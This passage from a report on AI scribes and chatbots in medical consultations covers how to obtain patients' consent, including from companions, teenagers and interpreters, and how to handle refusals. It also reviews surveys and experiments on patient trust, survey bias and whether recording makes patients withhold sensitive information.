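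| "You can say no, or ask me to stop at any time, and you'll get the same care." | Voluntary choice |
| "What questions do you have about that?" | Comprehension |
| "Is everyone here happy for me to start recording?" | Authorisation |

The second sentence must match the clinic's contract with the vendor. If the clinic can't say it truthfully, it has to change the sentence or the vendor. If the tool does more than write notes, the doctor should add, "It may also suggest a diagnosis or treatment." Patients may still misunderstand the statement, but asking "What questions do you have?" makes it easier for them to admit confusion than asking "Is that OK?"

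Some published scripts are less accurate. Baum suggests telling patients that the AI "only records medical details we discuss". Scribes generally record the whole conversation, so a patient told this could wrongly think her remarks about her family weren't recorded. California's script is more accurate, but doesn't mention the outside company.

### Companions, children and interpreters

In an all-party state, a daughter who comes with the patient also has to agree to the recording, and so does anyone listening on the phone. McDermott recommends getting companions' consent in general. If someone comes in halfway through, the doctor should pause the recording and ask again. Louisiana's law doesn't mention companions, so a clinic there needs its own rule.

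For a young child, a parent or guardian normally decides, though the doctor should also explain the recording to a child who is old enough to understand. The parent suing Dayton Children's Hospital claims that nobody told them the scribe was on, according to Van Alstin. Doctors need to be more careful with teenagers. A 15-year-old may want to talk about contraception once her father has left the room, and his earlier consent shouldn't cover that part of the visit. The doctor should stop the scribe, ask her whether she wants that part recorded, and check whether her father can read the note online. The age at which she can decide for herself depends on local law and the kind of care.

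When the patient needs an interpreter, the clinician has to ask for consent through the interpreter before the recording starts. The interpreter must also agree, because their voice will be recorded. An interpreter who joins by phone can't see that a scribe is running, so they need to be told. A professional interpreter is safer than a relative, who may cut the explanation short and tell the patient to say yes.

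A scribe can also make the interpreter's job harder. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter critical of AI, reports that physicians who work with interpreters say colleagues accustomed to scribes slip into technical language for the sake of the note.

### When a patient refuses or changes their mind

If a patient withdraws consent during the visit, the clinician should stop the recording at once, and nobody should ask why. The clinic also needs a rule for what it has already recorded. It could use that part to draft the note and then delete it as usual, or delete it immediately and have the doctor write the whole note. If the software allows early deletion, the patient should choose.

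If the recording stops halfway through the visit, the draft may read like a complete note even though it leaves out what the patient said afterwards, which may include her most important concern. The doctor has to add the rest from memory, preferably before the next patient comes in.

A patient may also want to pause the scribe for one subject. Lawrence and colleagues suggest letting patients agree to a scribe for routine visits but not for mental health assessments. On video calls, the doctor should check that the recording has stopped, because McDermott warns that some tools may keep recording after someone mutes the call or hangs up.

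If a patient refuses the recording, the doctor must still document the visit and should tell her so, particularly if she objects because she wants something kept out of her record. Leaving something out of the record is a separate request, which the doctor may not be able to grant.

A patient who refuses AI note-taking should get the same appointment, length of visit and treatment options as anyone else. The doctor will probably look at the keyboard more, and can say so if the patient asks what difference refusing makes. The clinic should note the refusal where staff will see it, so that the patient doesn't have to defend it at every visit, but she should be free to change her mind. The clinic should also count refusals for each clinician. If one doctor's patients never refuse while a colleague's sometimes do, the first doctor may be pressing patients to agree or not asking them at all.

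## What patients prefer and what makes them trust or distrust AI

Trust is how a patient feels about an AI tool, while trustworthiness is whether the tool does its job accurately and safely. A patient can therefore trust a bad tool or distrust a good one. Surveys of patients measure trust, so they can help a clinic predict how people will react to a tool but not how well it works.

### Misplaced trust and misplaced distrust

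Suppose one clinic's scribe often records the wrong drug, and the doctors seldom check its drafts. The woman with the painful knee trusts it anyway, because she has known her doctor for 20 years. Another clinic checks 300 notes a year against the recordings, corrects the mistakes and has a strict contract with its vendor, but a patient there has read about a lawsuit and doesn't want the scribe used at all. Both patients' reasons are understandable but have little to do with how good the scribe is.

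One New York patient in the study by Lawrence and colleagues assumed that a leading hospital would use an AI scribe only after rigorous testing and approval by lawyers and privacy specialists. That assumption isn't safe, because Ontario's purchasing agency approved 12 products that had recorded the wrong drug in the agency's own test.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), 2,280 people across two studies read identical medical advice that supposedly came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with an AI. Those who thought an AI was involved rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it.

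### What patients say about each job

The evidence on intake chatbots comes mostly from small groups. Brodeur and colleagues interviewed 20 patients who had used AMIE in Boston. The patients liked organising their thoughts before a short appointment and preferred AMIE's detailed questions to the usual checklist. They said they would use it for ordinary primary care problems but not for emergencies, and some worried about privacy. In the larger PreA trial, patients who used the chatbot were more satisfied than the control group.

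Desai, Dobes and colleagues (2026), in *Patient- and Caregiver-Informed Considerations for the Design and Implementation*, held discussions with 16 American patient and caregiver advocates about examples including a tool that asks a patient about a cough and sends the doctor a summary. Participants accepted such tools as long as a human oversaw them and patients could opt out or reach a person. One compared it to a relationship in which "one party needs to say, 'This isn't working for me.'" Participants also feared having to repeat everything to a doctor who hadn't read the summary, which is a realistic fear because the Boston clinicians did not always get to read AMIE's output before the visit.

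People want AI to inform the doctor's treatment decisions but not to make them. Spurway, Flanagan and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence–Supported Shared Decision-Making in UK Primary Care*, interviewed 18 people with several long-term conditions. Each saw a mock-up of a tool that compared antidepressants for an invented patient and predicted how each drug would affect her other illnesses. Many found it useful, and one thought it could remind a GP to consider a patient's kidneys.

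They also had doubts. Some struggled with abbreviations such as HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, and many wondered how a GP would explain all this in ten minutes. Others feared that the GP would feel pressure to agree with the algorithm, or asked whether drug companies had influenced it. One man wondered whether the aim was better care or saving money. The interviews took place in early 2024 and used a static picture, so they are better evidence of what patients would ask about such a tool than of how patients would behave when using it.

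*Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* asked 524 US adults whom they would trust most with a complex diagnosis. Most (63%) chose a doctor working alone, 27% chose a doctor who decides first and then consults AI, and 8% chose an AI whose diagnosis a doctor checks.

There is more evidence on what patients think of AI scribes than of other AI tools in the consultation. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults, carried out in April for Healthwatch, which gathers patients' views of health services in England. Of those polled, 45% were comfortable with a scribe that records and summarises a visit, but only 37% with one that writes letters afterwards.

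Three smaller surveys covered patients at particular clinics. Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*, surveyed patients at UC Davis Health in California before it began using AI scribes. Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026), in *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, gave questionnaires to patients in the waiting room of an English fracture clinic. Shah, Murtagh and colleagues (2026), in *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, surveyed Stanford patients after a visit in which the clinician used one.

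| Survey | People | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthwatch | 4,039 adults | 38% support the NHS rollout | 37% |
| Leiserowitz and colleagues | 1,893 patients, before scribes arrived | 48% expect a good effect on visits | 19% |
| Kathiramalai and colleagues | 54 patients, before their appointment | 48% likely to opt in | 24% |
| Shah and colleagues | 2,202 patients, after a visit with a scribe | 74% want it again | 19% |

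Opponents in the Healthwatch poll felt more strongly than supporters, with 21% strongly opposed and 11% strongly in favour.

Patients who had experienced a scribe were the most positive, partly because it let clinicians pay them more attention. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an evaluation in outpatient clinics, 68% of the patients surveyed said that the clinician spent more time than usual speaking directly to them. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, a study in Singapore, observers measured more eye contact when clinicians used a scribe, and 24 of the 39 patients surveyed would recommend it to other doctors.

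### Why satisfied patients may not be typical

Shah and colleagues surveyed only patients whose visit had included a scribe, so anyone who had refused it was left out. They don't know what share of patients responded, and they note that people who like technology may have been more likely to respond. About 60% of respondents were 70 or older. The survey didn't ask about privacy, trust or accuracy.

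Doctors can skew surveys of patients' views by choosing whom to use the scribe with before patients get a choice. Some of the New York clinicians relied on a "gut feeling" to identify "the patients who won't like it", and used the scribe selectively. A clinic that surveys only the patients its doctors selected will find that most are happy.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Of 1,000 patients, 100 refuse the scribe, 540 use it and like it, and 360 use it and don't like it. If 25% of those who like it answer the survey, but only 10% of those who don't, the clinic gets 135 favourable answers and 36 unfavourable ones. It can then report that 79% of patients like the scribe, when only 54% of all 1,000 do.

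The patients who answer a survey can be unrepresentative, as they were in the UC Davis survey. About one in five patients completed it. Of these, 87% were over 50, compared with 45% of the clinics' patients, and 69% were White, compared with 37%.

A clinic can reduce the problem by looking at the satisfaction scores it already collects from all kinds of visits. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot at one medical group, these scores did not change for the doctors who used a scribe. This suggests that the scribe did not greatly harm patients' experience, but also that its benefit may be smaller than patients' answers to direct questions suggest. A clinic that runs its own survey should include patients who refused and report how many people didn't answer.

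### How answers differ between groups

Age has no consistent effect on patients' attitudes. At UC Davis, 31% of patients aged 18 to 30 expected a scribe to have a bad effect, compared with 18% of those over 50, though the younger group had only 64 patients. In the fracture clinic, older patients objected most. Eight of the 21 patients aged 60 or over wanted no AI at all, compared with four of the 18 under 45 and none of the 15 in between. These numbers are small and the results are mixed, so a receptionist has no good reason to guess from a patient's age whether they will accept AI.

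Asian patients were the most positive in both Californian surveys. At Stanford, 86% of them found the scribe helpful, compared with 78% of Black patients and 74% of White patients. Both surveys covered only English speakers, so they excluded patients who need an interpreter.

Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, a national survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that 86% of White adults wanted to know if AI helped to make a diagnosis, compared with 72% of Hispanic and 64% of Black adults. Black and Hispanic adults were more likely to say that they weren't sure, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that they trust AI more.

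Men were somewhat more positive than women in both the Healthwatch and Stanford surveys. Healthwatch also found more support among Londoners and financially comfortable people, and more scepticism among disabled people. Some of that scepticism comes from experience. For example, one person with a communication disability found that the AI's notes didn't match what they had meant to say.

Illness can make people more hopeful about AI or more wary of it. Some of the advocates in Desai and colleagues' study had been misdiagnosed for years and doubted that AI would solve the underlying problems. Another participant, who often had to wait three to six months to see a doctor, thought an AI tool that asked follow-up questions would be "super helpful".

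### What happens when a doctor mentions AI

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, tested how a doctor's use of AI changes people's opinion of the doctor. They showed 1,276 US adults adverts for invented family doctors. Some adverts said the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, while the control group's adverts didn't mention AI. People then rated the doctor from 1 to 5.

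| Rating | No mention of AI | Administration | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to book | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Any mention of AI lowered all four ratings slightly, and what the doctor used it for made no significant difference. No advert mentioned another kind of software, so part of the effect may be a dislike of doctors who advertise their technology.

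In a Chinese experiment, the AI's role mattered more. Jiang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *More AI, Less Care-Seeking?*, asked 2,790 people to imagine seeing a family doctor about a persistent headache. The doctor had 15 years' experience in every version, but the AI did more in some versions than in others. The table shows how willing people were, on a scale from 1 to 7, to stay with this doctor when the AI was a general-purpose LLM.

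| What the AI does | What the doctor does | Willingness to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Relies on their own experience | 5.94 |
| Organises the records | Makes the decision | 5.24 |
| Suggests a diagnosis | Checks it before deciding | 5.19 |
| Produces the plan | Follows it completely | 4.16 |

People objected most when the doctor handed the decision over to the AI. As long as the doctor checked its work, they accepted an AI that suggested a diagnosis almost as readily as one that sorted the records. People who used AI more often were slightly more willing to stay. Participants joined through links that people shared with one another, so the averages may not represent China, but the comparison between versions is fair because participants were randomly assigned to them.

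In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) tested whether patients' trust depends on the kind of AI support a doctor uses and when the doctor sees it. In two German experiments, with 489 and 570 people, participants imagined visits to an eye doctor. In the first, they rated their trust in the doctor's decision at 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features in an image, and at 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. In the second, that difference disappeared if the doctor had examined the image before seeing the AI's suggestion. Willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly in either experiment.

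Patients are more relaxed about AI when they discuss their own doctors. In the focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said that their opinion of their doctor wouldn't change if the doctor used AI, and some would think more highly of a doctor who kept up with technology. People can be wrong about how they would react, but these participants were thinking of someone they knew, while the doctors in the adverts and the German scenarios were strangers. Merlo and colleagues add that where studies found lower satisfaction, patients were mainly less satisfied with the AI-supported care, not with the doctor, and that this was more common in simulations. Mentioning AI therefore probably does a doctor less harm with existing patients than with new ones.

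None of this is a good reason not to tell patients about AI. In the Pew Research Center survey, 72% of Americans said it was extremely or very important that a doctor tell them about AI in their care. Two people told Healthwatch they felt "violated" because they found out only afterwards that AI had been used.

### How attitudes changed after using AMIE

The Boston patients completed a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI before chatting with AMIE, straight after the chat and after seeing the doctor. Their attitudes improved after the chat and changed little after the appointment. They saw AI as more useful and had fewer concerns about it.

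The improvement among these patients is real, but AMIE may not have caused all of it. The study had no control group, and before patients answered the second questionnaire, the supervising doctor talked to them, addressed their concerns and corrected any errors. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, but only 140 eligible patients agreed by phone to take part, and they were paid. People who dislike chatbots were probably less likely to volunteer.

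The questionnaire also measured attitudes to AI in general. One good conversation with a closely supervised research system is weak evidence about other AI products, so some patients may have come away trusting those products more than was justified. Most patients' ratings of AMIE itself were favourable on nearly every point. The exceptions were whether it would keep their information confidential and whether it was honest and trustworthy, where more patients gave neutral ratings. That caution is reasonable, because patients can't tell from a chat where their data goes.

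### Whether recording makes patients hold back

Many of the New York patients expected to say less about mental health, sex or illicit activity when a scribe was on, but 63% said it would make no difference in a routine physical examination. Healthwatch found a similar pattern for comfort, which fell from 48% for a routine health check to 29% for sexual health, 28% for mental health and 23% for domestic abuse. In the fracture clinic, 16 of 54 patients said they would be less open about their concerns.

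None of these surveys reports a separate figure for immigration status. Patients who fear deportation have reason to worry about a recording, and the New York results for illicit activity suggest that many would hold back. One patient in that study was "terrified" that someone could use information about women's health against her.

These are predictions, and people may behave differently once they are talking to a doctor they like. The best evidence from real visits comes from *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026), which studied 17 family doctors in the Toronto area. Seven described patients who seemed to hold back or asked for the scribe to be turned off. One man refused to have a sensitive problem recorded even after the doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought he didn't want "somebody else to formulate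 an opinion or note on him", a concern that better data protection would not have resolved. Doctors can describe only the patients who speak up or look uncomfortable, so they may miss others who quietly change the subject.

A scribe could also make some patients more open. A doctor in the outpatient evaluation said it allowed better eye contact during conversations about domestic violence, and a Toronto doctor's mental health patients reportedly felt more heard. Even without a scribe, some patients are reluctant to speak freely when they see the clinician writing about them, according to psychiatrists interviewed for *Pursuit of Digital Innovation in Psychiatric Data Handling Practices in Ireland*.

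A fair test would therefore randomly assign patients to a visit with a scribe or one where the doctor types. Afterwards, researchers could use an anonymous questionnaire that the clinic never sees to ask patients whether they had wanted to discuss their mental health, sex, drugs or immigration status, and whether they had done so. The researchers could not record the typed visits to check the answers, because recording might make patients hold back. Patients who refused the scribe would have to stay in the scribe group for the analysis, or the results would leave out the most worried people.

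Suppose that 20% of patients with something sensitive to say hold it back when the doctor types the notes, and 30% do when an AI scribe is used. A study would need about 290 such patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the scribe raised the figure only to 25%, the study would need about 1,100 in each group. A third group, whose doctors offered to pause the scribe for sensitive subjects, could show whether the offer solves the problem.

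### What gives patients a good reason to trust

Clinics often try to raise trust by explaining the tool, having a doctor vouch for it or letting patients refuse it. Ideally, these measures would raise trust in good tools and lower it in bad ones. None of these studies tested that directly, for example by giving the same explanation to patients with an accurate scribe and patients with a poor one.

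In the Healthwatch poll, 63% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if someone explained how their data would be used. Yet in New York, a fuller explanation reduced the number of patients who agreed. This is probably because people in the poll imagined a reassuring explanation, while the New York patients read an actual one that mentioned the companies involved. An explanation has still worked if a patient says no after learning who gets the recording. Explanations can also correct misunderstandings. One person told Healthwatch that their father had expected the conversation to be with another doctor, not a device that took notes.

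A doctor's recommendation often doesn't change patients' minds. In the fracture clinic, 19 of 54 patients said it would make them more likely to agree, 29 said it would make no difference and six said it would make them less likely to agree. A recommendation is a good reason to trust a tool only if the doctor knows how well it works. Many of the New York clinicians were unsure how the data was stored, and one Toronto doctor didn't feel confident answering patients' questions about it. A recommendation would help more if the doctor could say, "I've compared its notes with the recordings, and it sometimes gets doses wrong, so I always check those."

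Training doctors in AI's limits and errors may reassure patients more than it should. In the survey of 524 Americans, 94% said this training was at least very important for their trust in doctors who use AI. But the doctors in Pakistan had such training and still made more mistakes when ChatGPT's suggestions were wrong. In the Healthwatch poll, 69% of people would be more comfortable if clinicians committed to checking the scribe's work, but that commitment could reassure patients even if doctors signed drafts without reading them.

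The right to refuse AI lets patients act on their doubts about it. Pew found that 53% of Americans thought they had little or no say in whether AI is used in their care, and 63% wanted more say. None of the experiments described here varied whether patients could refuse, so it isn't clear how much this right affects trust.

Published error rates are the best guide patients have to whether a tool deserves their trust, but no experiment seems to have tested how patients react to them. The rates could also mislead patients, because they depend heavily on how strictly reviewers count errors. A clinic could avoid much of this problem by reporting one kind of serious error in plain words, such as "We checked 300 notes against the recordings last year, and two had the wrong drug or dose." It should give the same figure for notes that doctors wrote themselves, if it has one.

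Two other measures could improve both care and trust. Doctors can form their own view before looking at the AI's suggestion. This is a sensible guard against automation bias and, judging by the German experiments, wins more trust from patients. Clinics can also let patients read their notes, which 17 of the 55 fracture clinic patients said would make them more comfortable. One patient who contacted Healthwatch found a wrong diagnosis in an AI summary and eventually got it corrected. But that patient was a healthcare professional, and many others would not have recognised the mistake, so the doctor still has to check the note first.
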